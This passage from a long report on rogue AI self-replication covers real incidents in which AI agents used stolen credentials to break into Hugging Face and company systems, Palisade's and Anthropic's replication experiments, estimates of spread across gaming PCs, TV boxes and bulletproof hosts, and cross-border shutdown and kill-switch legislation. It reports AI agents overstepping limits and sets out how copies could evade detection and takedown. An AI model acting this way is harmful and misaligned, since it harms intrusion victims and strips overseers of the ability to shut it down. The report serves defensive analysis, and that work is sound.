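| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | 41 Hugging Face servers and administrator-level access to a cluster | User and internal credentials | Hugging Face's servers and outside accounts, to carry out the attack | None known |
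| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's database | Application and infrastructure credentials | None reported | No, according to Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its software package, then more of a security company's infrastructure | The security company's credentials | Those systems, to run the package | No, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic research model | A company's web application and the machine behind it | Credentials from an exposed page | None reported | No, according to Anthropic |

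The incident with the research model gives some evidence about searching for targets, which Palisade's tests left out. When the model couldn't reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and got into one. It stopped once it identified the victim as real, so one in 9,000 doesn't measure how often it could have succeeded. It was also looking for any vulnerable machine, not one with GPUs, which would have been harder to find.

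Detection also varied widely between incidents. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it and the security company had lost its credentials. The earliest break-ins date from April, and Anthropic didn't discover any until late July. The two victims that noticed nothing might have spotted a running copy of a model more easily than a stolen password, because a copy occupies a GPU, but they don't seem to have been looking closely.

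### How much the tests say about real networks

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who thought large file transfers would give an AI away, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thinks the outcome would be much less frightening in a company with even medium monitoring. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, since the company detected the attack itself. But Anthropic's cases suggest that plenty of organizations have weaker monitoring than that, and an AI could keep trying until it found one of them. It also doesn't have to send the weights from one hacked machine to the next, since in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face.

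In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, said that replicating something as powerful as Mythos isn't currently feasible because it takes too many resources. He is probably right about the largest models, but Qwen3.6-27B and the model in the Toronto-led worm each replicated on a single GPU. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, told Live Science that what was new was the rise from 6% to 81% within a year.

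The improvement across the tests matters, but it was in installing a model. Claude's success rate at breaking in was already 100% in 2025, so the tests can't show whether it got better at attacking well-defended machines. Installation had held Opus 4 back, but it is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. The real incidents show that agents can break into some companies. An agent that broke into a real victim's GPU server and installed a model there would be close to a full escape, and no experiment or incident described here went that far.

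The number of vulnerable GPU servers remains the most uncertain factor. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that a rogue AI could soon copy itself to "thousands of computers" and nobody could shut it down. That would require thousands of suitable computers. The earlier guess allowed for only about 130 exposed servers with an H100. If an AI could reach only those, doubling every 53 minutes would fill them in about six hours, and growth would then depend on new ones appearing. Raising the success rate from 33% to 81% would fill them sooner but would not increase their number.

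It is also uncertain whether AI agents would try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. This makes an accidental outbreak less likely, but a person could still tell an open-weight model to spread.

### The victim becomes the verified customer

An AI that broke into the GPU server rented by the design company from earlier examples would be using a legitimate customer's account. The provider has checked the company and its owners, the card is valid, and somebody pays the bill every month. If the provider asks whether a responsible person is in charge of the machine, the company will truthfully say yes. Palisade's chain across four countries worked the same way, because Palisade had rented the servers and remained the customer of record wherever the AI went.

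Stricter identity checks might give an AI that can't open its own account more reason to take over somebody else's. Verified contact details still help with cleanup, because a provider that receives a complaint knows whom to call.

A stolen cloud account can be more useful to an AI than a stolen machine, because the AI can use it to order more machines in the company's name. Weekly confirmations would work better against this than against a shell company with a paid director, because the request goes to someone who never ordered the machines and has good reason to object. That advantage is lost if the AI also controls that person's email and can answer for them.

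Providers could also require a fresh login, with a code from the owner's phone, before an account rents its first GPU. The login service in Pan and colleagues' experiment required only the credentials in the prompt. Many companies deliberately let programs start machines without a person present, so providers would have to limit the extra step to unusual orders.

Most of the remaining protection has to come from the victims. Credentials that expire after a few hours are of little use to an agent that finds them a month later. Companies can also search public datasets for their own leaked credentials and cancel them, since anyone could have found the 14 that OpenAI's agents used. But cancelling a credential doesn't remove software an intruder has installed, so someone still has to inspect the machines.

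Installing security updates quickly may matter more against an AI than against an ordinary worm. WannaCry, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues gave their worm public information about flaws disclosed after its model's training ended, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A company that patches one flaw may still have others that the worm can try. Patches would not have protected the companies that Claude got into through weak passwords.

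The remaining defense is the victim's own monitoring. A small company will probably investigate if its only GPU server suddenly slows down, but a company that rents a thousand GPUs might not notice the loss of one, especially if the AI picks a machine that somebody forgot to switch off. The provider's billing records show which machines run around the clock, but only the company knows whether they should be running.

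## Running AI on consumer hardware and household devices

Cloud rules apply to companies that rent out computers, so they don't cover a gaming PC in someone's home. A person who wants to keep a rogue AI running can host a copy on one. An AI could also hijack machines in other people's homes, where there is no security team and the owner may not notice for months.

A home machine is also cheap to run. A gaming PC that draws 350 watts uses about 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs roughly $1.40 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a rented H100 costs $84 a day. A copy on a helper's PC could therefore cover its running costs with earnings far too small to cover a cloud bill. This makes it very hard to stop small models from surviving, but how far an AI could grow on such hardware is a separate question.

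### How much computing power people own

To produce a token, a chip has to read all of a model's active weights from memory. A mid-range gaming card reads roughly 300 GB per second, so it can run a 9-billion-parameter model, stored as 4.5 GB, at up to about 65 tokens per second. A recent PC without such a card reads perhaps 80 GB per second and can run the same model at up to 18 tokens per second. Either is fast enough for an agent. An H100's lead over the gaming card is much larger when it serves many conversations at once, because it can do roughly 20 times as much arithmetic.

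Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year, but nobody knows exactly how many are in use or how good they are. The machine counts in the table are round assumptions, and the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The value for TV boxes follows from Anthropic's measurements.

| Machine | Assumed number in use | Each one's share of an H100 | Total in H100-equivalents |
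|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs with at least 8 GB of graphics memory | 100 million | 1/20 | 5 million |
| Other recent PCs | 500 million | 1/1,000 | 500,000 |
| TV boxes and similar devices | 100 million | 1/50,000 | 2,000 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In theory, then, gaming PCs have up to a third as much capacity as data centers did at that time. An AI could use very little of it, because many of these PCs are switched off for most of the day, most install security updates automatically, and their owners notice when games start to stutter. Scattered machines are also poorly suited to running one large model together.

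A rogue AI that hijacked one gaming PC in a thousand would have about 5,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than ten times what Ho's stolen cloud computing would rent in 2026, but only about 0.03% of Epoch's total.

TV boxes are much less useful to an intruder than gaming cards, since it takes about 2,500 of them to do the work of one card. They attract intruders because they are badly defended.

### How soon strong models fit on one gaming card

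The best models run in data centers, but small models catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top-of-the-line gaming graphics card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. This comparison used general benchmarks, and developers of small models may tune them for such tests. The lag could therefore be longer for a task with many dependent steps, such as installing a model on an unfamiliar machine.

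In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, installed a working model on a hacked machine in 81% of runs. If Epoch's lag applied to that skill, a model that can run on a gaming card would reach the same level between August 2026 and February 2027. Qwen3.6-27B already succeeded in 33% of runs in the same tests. It takes up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a good gaming card, although rounding its weights to 4 bits might make it less reliable.

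The lag is weak evidence about household devices, because a cheap TV box has 4 GB or less of slow memory, compared with 32 GB of fast memory on a top gaming card.

### Anthropic's three experiments

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models, studied those weaker devices. Its paper *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on them. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the study divides replication into five steps: the model finds a target, gains the right to run programs on it, transfers the weights and supporting software, starts inference there, and repeats the process from the new machine. Each of the study's three experiments covered some of these steps.

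One experiment tested whether household devices could run a fairly capable model. The researchers connected the 15 TV boxes mentioned earlier and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. The model has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and was too large for any single box. The connected boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 25,000 words a day. That is too slow for a conversation but fast enough for a program that doesn't need quick responses.

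A single device can run a smaller model much faster. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a household control board with 4 GB of memory. It produced about 13 tokens per second, 33 times as fast as Anthropic's 15 boxes, while the board carried on with its normal job. But when Saxton gave the model a list of three devices it could control and asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list, it issued the command anyway. Saxton wanted to try the version with 4 billion parameters, but it needed 3.6 GB of memory and the board had only 3 GB to spare.

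In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether a small model could set up inference on hardware it had no ready-made instructions for. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. The types included small Nvidia Jetson boards, Macs, a PC with a gaming card, Xeon servers, a Google TPU and AMD's MI300X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The last two are data-center chips, so the result is better evidence of versatility than of success on household devices.

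The model also improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that its success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Only the notes changed between generations, not the model's weights. At these rates, the average number of attempts per successful setup falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The notes would also weaken one of the defenders' advantages, because later copies would no longer repeat all the mistakes of earlier ones.

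The remaining experiment tested whether an agent could spread across a network of eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud. The agent started on one device and tried to reach the others through a debugging port that required no password. Using GLM-5.2, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices and ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* wrongly describes this as GLM-5.2 copying itself. Tom's Hardware explains that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could have asked a larger one for help, but none managed to do so usefully.

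GLM-5.2 could spread but didn't fit on the devices, which could only run models that lacked this ability. If defenders had switched off GLM-5.2's server, the remaining Llama copies would have had little ability to continue. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this gap, writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by NDTV).

### A fleet of two million TV boxes

Anthropic also estimated what a successful replicator could gain, using a fleet about the size of the Kimwolf botnet. With 15 devices per copy of the Gemma model, the calculation is:

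2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

Anthropic puts this at about 40 H100-equivalents, or five eight-chip servers, which would cost about $3,400 a day to rent. The true number is probably lower, because the estimate assumes that an H100 produces only 1,300 tokens per second with the same model. An H100 can read the 2 GB of active weights about 1,675 times per second for a single conversation, and it produces more tokens in total when it handles many conversations at once. Volny.centrum.cz therefore gives 40 as the upper limit.

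How long such a fleet would take to build depends on the time each copy needs to set up another. From the number of tokens used in the setup experiments and the speed of the TV boxes, Anthropic estimated 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model and 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If every copy set up one more in each period and none ever failed or disappeared, the Gemma fleet would take

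17 × 71 hours ≈ 50 days, or 17 × 150 hours ≈ 106 days.

Anthropic did not measure a success rate for Gemma that fits this calculation, so the next table is based on the smaller Qwen model's success rates and the assumption that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

| Setups that succeed | Days at 71 hours per attempt | Days at 150 hours per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 106 |
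| 84% | 57 | 121 |
| 45% | 94 | 198 |

Failed setups only slow the growth, but losing machines could stop it, because a copy spread over 15 boxes stops working if any one goes offline. If each box has a 3% daily chance of going offline, the lower of the two loss rates that Xu and colleagues' scans imply for exposed AI servers, then all 15 stay online for a full day only 63% of the time, and the average copy survives for 2.2 days. A copy needs at least three days to set up a successor, so it leaves about 0.7 successors on average and the population shrinks. For the population to grow, each box would need a daily loss rate below about 2.3% at the faster setup speed and 1.1% at the slower one.

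An AI could get around this by keeping spare boxes to replace lost ones. But fewer copies could then run on the same number of devices, and a copy would still have to recover whatever it was working on when its box disappeared. TV boxes that are always plugged in may also be more stable than the servers in those scans, some of which only changed address.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to find and break into 15 new boxes for each copy. It also assumes that one setup covers all 15. If a copy had to work out each box separately, setup could take up to 15 times as long, though the copy would presumably reuse whatever worked on the first. Vulnerable boxes would also become scarcer as the fleet grew, and criminals would compete for them too.

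Anthropic also left out the effect of distance between boxes. Its boxes shared a local network, but few homes contain 15 TV boxes, so a real copy would be spread across many households. If the model's layers were divided among the boxes and each hop over the internet took 50 milliseconds, a token would take about 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, which is tolerable. Other ways of splitting a model would be much slower because they need many exchanges between boxes for every layer.

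An AI could copy itself faster on better hardware. At 0.39 tokens per second, a TV box would generate about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. A gaming PC producing 50 tokens per second would generate as many in 35 to 70 minutes, close to the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade measured for each copy on GPU servers. The doubling time of days is therefore due to the slowness of TV boxes and doesn't indicate how fast an AI could spread among gaming PCs, where the harder problem would be gaining access to them.

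### The end-of-2026 projection and its critics

Zhou and Freeman projected that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match the capability of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They based this on past improvement in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They said working replicators might be possible "soon after". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, turned this into the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

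A model could match GLM-5.2's score on the index and still be unable to replicate itself, because the index measures general ability and a small model with the same score may be worse at long tasks. The evidence for GLM-5.2 itself shows only that it could spread through an open port while running on someone else's server. A 30-billion-parameter model would also still need a group of TV boxes to run.

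Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo.tv (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap TVs did not amount to a security crisis. That fairly describes the situation in October 2026, but it is a weaker reply to the projection of what small models will soon be able to do, and to the setup experiment, which did not involve cheap TVs.

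Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech raised more technical objections, telling Engadget that the break-in step was trivial and that "self-replicating" was somewhat of a misnomer. A worm puts a full copy of itself on each new machine, whereas Anthropic's largest working example had split one model across 15 machines. He also said that some worms change their code and behavior as they spread, and that an AI botnet would need to retrain its models to do the equivalent. The inherited notes come closest to this, but they change only the information a copy has.

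The objection that the model was split across devices is partly about the definition of replication. A group of 15 boxes that set up another group of 15 would be replicating in the sense that matters for growth, even if no single box held a whole model. Bailey's objection about the break-in is stronger, because gaining access to a well-defended device could be the hardest step, and the experiment skipped it. But according to volny.centrum.cz, some of the boxes that Kimwolf infected had left the factory with the same kind of port open, so skipping that step was less artificial for the least secure devices on the market.

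Tom's Hardware objected mainly to the economics. It calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent work, even at 28 hours each, and would yield less computing power than a few server modules with older GPUs. The comparison of computing power is convincing. The 6,300-year figure is less convincing because it is a measure of total work rather than elapsed time, and the number of agents doubles as the fleet doubles. It also includes a separate setup for every device. If one setup covers 15 boxes, the whole fleet takes about 1,100 agent-years at 71 hours per setup, and the last 66,000 copies would do half of that work in three days.

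The same article argued that moving the weights and connecting the boxes would generate so much traffic that the fleet would be very easy to detect. This seems doubtful for TV boxes. At 4 bits, the Gemma model takes up 13 GB, so each box would download less than 1 GB, no more than a film. If the model were split by layers across the boxes, and they passed along as much data per token as in Wijk's example, each would send about 12 kB per second, much less than a video call. A defender would be more likely to detect the fleet by looking for unusual destinations, or for TV boxes that upload large files.

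Other experts differ on how near the danger is but do not dismiss it. Geo.tv reports that Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by a worm that could improvise, and that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown but "not zero". Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget at the end of October that he would have started to worry around summer 2027, about half a year later than Anthropic's date, which is a small gap for such a forecast. Engadget also raised the possibility that the post was marketing, since Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after it. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies were worried about each other's recklessness.

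No public test of the projection was known by late November 2026, and its deadline had not yet passed. The obvious test is to repeat the eight-device experiment with the newest small models, but have each copy run on the hardware it has just taken over and plan its next step there. A small model reaching GLM-5.2's score on a benchmark would be weaker evidence.

### Removing an AI from people's homes

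Zhou and Freeman recommend that internet providers look for unusual traffic, notify the customer and quarantine the connection until the device is clean. According to NDTV, this approach cleared 92% of infections within 14 days during the Mirai outbreak, compared with 74% where customers were not notified. If the rate was constant, about 17% of the remaining infections disappeared each day with this approach, and about 9% where customers were not notified.

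A loss of 17% a day would destroy a fleet in which each copy needed 15 boxes, but it might not stop a model that fit on one device. An infected device would last about five and a half days on average. If a copy matched Qwen3.5-9B's pace of one setup every 28 to 51 hours, it would create roughly three to five new copies in that time. Stopping the spread would then require faster quarantine or fewer vulnerable devices. The Mirai figures also cover only identified infections, and an AI that produced little noticeable network traffic could go unidentified for longer.

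Manufacturers can reduce the supply of vulnerable devices. Britain bans easily guessable default passwords on connected products, and standard Android protects its debugging port in several ways that some cheap TV boxes leave out. These measures mostly affect new devices, so an unsupported box already in someone's home may stay vulnerable until its owner throws it away.

Developers of open-weight models can offer less protection. Canal told Engadget that no robust safeguard existed to stop such a model from acting as a worm, because people can easily remove the safeguards developers build in. Bailey expects the useful defenses to be familiar ones: updates, good passwords and isolating devices from one another. He thinks even a misbehaving agent would struggle against well-secured devices.

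A fleet of weak devices could still help an AI get better hardware. Zhou and Freeman see slow replicators as a warning of more aggressive ones that could break into better-defended machines or steal access keys to commercial models. Two million hijacked boxes provide little computing power, but each has an ordinary home internet connection, and criminals already use such boxes to disguise where their traffic comes from. An AI that applied for a cloud account through one of these connections would look more like a household customer than one that applied from a known data-center address. Cleaning up household devices therefore also protects cloud providers' checks.

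## Providers that do not check, and shutdowns across borders

An AI that one provider turns away can apply to another with weaker checks. Many companies in countries with different laws sell computing power, and a few promise customers that they will ignore the police. The benefit to a rogue AI depends on how many GPUs such companies have and how quickly anyone can shut down a machine in another country.

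### Where the checks are weakest

A small GPU cloud may have no one assigned to investigate abuse, and it can't afford to lose many customers. A reseller rents machines from a larger company and rents them out again, so the larger company sees only the reseller. A colocation provider rents floor space, electricity and a network connection to customers who bring their own machines. It has little reason to ask who uses those machines, but it knows how much electricity each customer ordered, and a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary server.

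Customers can also come back under another name. Dmytro Rashevskyi, who ran a service that hid the origin of ransomware attacks, used false identities to buy servers from companies that might have refused him because of past complaints, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). His service operated from 2014 until police dismantled it in May 2026.

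"Bulletproof" hosts knowingly rent to criminals and ignore complaints. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that these hosts increasingly resell machines stolen or leased from legitimate providers. A strict provider may therefore be hosting a bulletproof host's customers without knowing it.

One such host, Virtualine, began selling an "additional protection plan" in March 2026. If the police sent an official request, Virtualine would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). A rogue AI could use such a plan to keep its server running after a police request.

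Large providers miss prohibited customers too. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists read through Chinese procurement documents.

### How much AI hardware lax providers hold

Nobody seems to have published a count of the GPUs at providers that don't check their customers. The best available numbers come from police seizures and cover servers of any kind. Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers from the successor to Stark Industries, a host that Russian hackers used, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026). Dutch police also took dozens of Virtualine's physical servers, which ran hundreds of virtual ones for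 more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*.

Few of these machines are likely to have had GPUs, because the customers used them for things like phishing sites, botnets and flooding attacks.

The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network identifiers within a year. A generous guess is that 50 hosts would have 800 servers each, with eight H100s in one server out of every hundred. Together, the hosts would have 3,200 H100s, or about 0.7% of the chips in the large clusters that Air Street Press tracks.

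Commercial GPU companies could hold much more. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, US Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't restrict exports to it until November 2026. The allegations concern smuggling and don't show that Megaspeed would rent to anyone who asked. But the case suggests that a company with a lot of AI chips can stay in business for at least a year after the authorities become suspicious.

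### Why one lax provider is enough to survive but not to take over

A single lax provider would be enough for a self-replicating AI to survive, and even a host without GPUs could store a dormant copy. Police in three countries began warning the hosting provider Virtualine in January 2026 about a criminal forum on one of its servers, and the forum was still online when the FBI seized Virtualine's main domain in October.

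The number of copies at such a provider would grow quickly until the machines ran out. A copy that lasted nine months and set up a new one every ten days would leave about 27 successors if enough machines were available. If the provider had 3,200 H100s, which is a generous guess, and each ran one copy of a small model, the population would stop growing at 3,200.

These copies could also keep sending new ones to stricter providers. Suppose each of the 3,200 sets up one copy every ten days at a strict provider, where copies survive for five days on average and multiply at the same rate. A copy there leaves only half a successor, so the population at strict providers would die out by itself. But with 320 new arrivals a day, it would settle at

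320 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) = 3,200 copies.

The lax providers would in effect double their contribution, and closing them would eventually clear the copies from the strict providers too. Even so, 6,400 copies running on one H100 each would use only about 1.4% of the chips that Air Street Press counts. Lax providers could therefore sustain a population that was troublesome but far below parity.

Resellers are the main reason to doubt this conclusion, because they aren't limited to the machines they own. A lax reseller could rent thousands of GPUs from a strict cloud company and pass them on. But it would then be one of that company's larger customers, and the sales team could ask what the chips are for.

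### Cutting off a lax provider

A host needs other companies to connect it to the rest of the internet, and those companies can refuse to carry its traffic. The hosting company Stark Industries connected mainly through two companies. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark and one of the two, but not the other, the Dutch company MIRhosting.

News of the sanctions had leaked about 12 days earlier, and Stark's owners used that time to move its network to a new Dutch company, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). MIRhosting kept the new company online. The malicious traffic continued with little interruption until investigators seized the servers and arrested two men on 18 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the sanctions. Each man either denies the charges or has yet to answer them in court.

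CISA's guidance explains why blocking a network by its number often fails. A host can get a new number within two to five business days and move its internet addresses there. It may also spread its machines across several networks whose other customers are honest, so a block would also cut off those customers. The guidance suggests that internet providers agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts with one another. It also suggests that they block malicious address ranges for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and repeat the block if the host's abusive customers are still there.

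A network block would stop a copy of an AI from earning money or contacting other copies, but the copy could keep running on its own GPU. If its host reconnected under a new network number a week later, the copy could continue from where it left off.

Sanctions forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with a host. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that the ransomware group LockBit used. Dutch police said that week that they had seized 127 of the host's servers. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. Officials later accused Aeza of rebranding and shifting its infrastructure through front companies such as Hypercore, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*.

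In November 2025, the United States and Britain also sanctioned Hypercore. On the same day, they and Australia sanctioned Media Land, three of its leaders and three related businesses, according to the Associated Press article *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the action would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from attacks. It is unclear how much Media Land's business has shrunk since.

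Police seizures do more immediate damage, but Virtualine partly survived the FBI's seizure of its domain. Within hours, it published an open letter on a second domain, and the letter's author wrote that rebranding might take a day or less. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs cautioned that customers might still reach the underlying machines, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). Silent Push found parts of the network still reachable, though with much weaker connections.

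Governments have a form of leverage over GPU providers that they don't have over ordinary hosts, because nearly all the best chips come from a few suppliers. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule the same month to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Authorities who knew a chip's location would know which country's police to call, though not who was using the chip. A supplier could also refuse new chips to a cloud company that ignored complaints about rogue AI, although the company could keep using those it already had.

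The locations of the seized servers are also somewhat encouraging. Stark's successor and Virtualine both kept machines in Dutch data centers, where police could seize them. A GPU host with expensive hardware and high electricity needs would be even harder to move quickly.

### What money-laundering rules can teach

Banks have dealt for decades with customers who look for the least careful provider. American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, and the results look poor for that much spending. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized or froze less than 1% of the world's illicit money flows, and probably about 0.2%.

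That estimate is old, and it counts only the money that governments caught. It leaves out criminals who gave up or paid extra to avoid the checks. Virtualine offered Bitcoin addresses marked "NO-AML", for "no anti-money-laundering", so that customers could pay without worrying that anyone would flag the money, which suggests that the checks do hinder criminals.

A rogue AI would be easier to catch than dirty money in one respect, because a launderer needs a payment to get through only once, while an AI on a rented machine has to avoid detection every day. If a provider had a 5% chance of noticing a rogue copy on any given day, the copy would have about a 21% chance of lasting a month. Providers with a detection record like that of the banks would still not stop the AI from surviving, but repeated checks could remove copies fast enough to keep their number from growing.

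In banking, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, also puts pressure on whole countries by publicly listing those with weak money-laundering controls. Banks elsewhere then treat transactions with those countries more cautiously. Cloud computing has no comparable list. Governments could start one for GPU providers. There are far fewer GPU providers than banks, and they are easier to inspect because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity.

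### A shutdown, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026 show how fast a shutdown can be when one organization controls everything. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. The journalist Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that within about an hour, the institute had stopped the tests, isolated the machines and disabled access to the most capable models. It didn't need a court order, and it knew which machines to isolate.

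Suppose a Canadian hospital discovers a break-in and traces it to a GPU server in a Dutch data center. A rogue AI is running on the server, which a Singaporean reseller leased to a British shell company.

The hospital first has to complain to the network's owner, which it can identify from the internet address. The owner has to pass the complaint to the data center, which passes it to the reseller. Each company may take a day or two even if it wants to help. Bulletproof hosts deliberately slow this process. Some use temporary email addresses to answer complaints, or demand burdensome paperwork before acting on a police request.

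An honest provider can usually suspend a customer under its own terms of service, which is much faster than going to court. If the reseller refuses, the Canadian police have to ask the Dutch police for help, and a formal request between governments can take months. A break-in is a crime even if an AI is behind it, so a court could probably order the seizure of the server, but other governments may want to know who was responsible before they act. When RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise simulated a White House meeting about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants considered attribution key to shaping the international response.

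Switching the server off stops the AI at once but erases its memory, which may include its latest instructions and the addresses of other copies. Disconnecting the server from the network first preserves more evidence, but the AI keeps running and might delete files. A provider that controls a virtual machine can freeze it and save its state. At a colocation site, where the customer owns the machine, someone may have to go to the rack and unplug a cable.

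Investigators then need the disk, the access logs and the payment records, which in this example are spread across three countries. Privacy laws may prevent the companies from handing over this evidence without a formal request. It can be worth waiting for, as was the customer data that Dutch police obtained from Virtualine.

Other providers need a warning long before the investigation ends. They could search for the same wallet, internet addresses or file fingerprints. CISA recommends that companies share lists of malicious addresses through existing industry groups and remove addresses that now belong to honest users. But these lists were designed for network defense, and they don't identify which of a cloud company's own customers is a rogue AI.

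It is better to shut down all copies at once, because the others may react when the first stops responding. International police operations can do this on a large scale, but slowly. An Interpol operation across 72 countries and territories took down more than 45,000 malicious internet addresses and servers over six months, according to Computer Weekly's *Interpol obliterates cyber criminal infrastructure*. A population that doubled every 23 days, the slower estimate for the Kimwolf botnet, would grow about 250-fold in six months.

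In the earlier example, where each copy sets up a successor every ten days, the population shrinks only if copies are isolated, on average, less than ten days after setup. A chain of cooperating companies might act that quickly, but a process that depends on a formal request between governments almost certainly would not.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill aimed at AI developers, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the breach.

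Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

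As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw support for such measures in both parties but considered the timing uncertain, because Democrats would control Congress while Trump remained president.

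The bill probably would not have covered the incident that made it famous. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents began their attack in an internal test with an unreleased model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to resolve an intrusion immediately, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He worries that companies would do only the required minimum.

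The bill would be useful against an AI that still runs on its developer's machines or sends requests to them, but it would do little about a copy elsewhere, because the developer cannot shut down a server in somebody else's data center. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the concern that a model might copy itself across the internet to avoid shutdown. Small open-weight models would also fall far below the bill's cost threshold.

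Fifteen days is a long time for other providers to wait for a report they need, because a population of self-replicating AIs that doubled every nine days would more than triple before the deadline. A duty to warn cloud companies within hours, even with incomplete information, would do more to stop self-replication, and the full report could follow.

### Drastic options against a global rogue AI

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines three kinds that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone. It assumes the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government.

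| Option | Possible effect on the AI | Main obstacle | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
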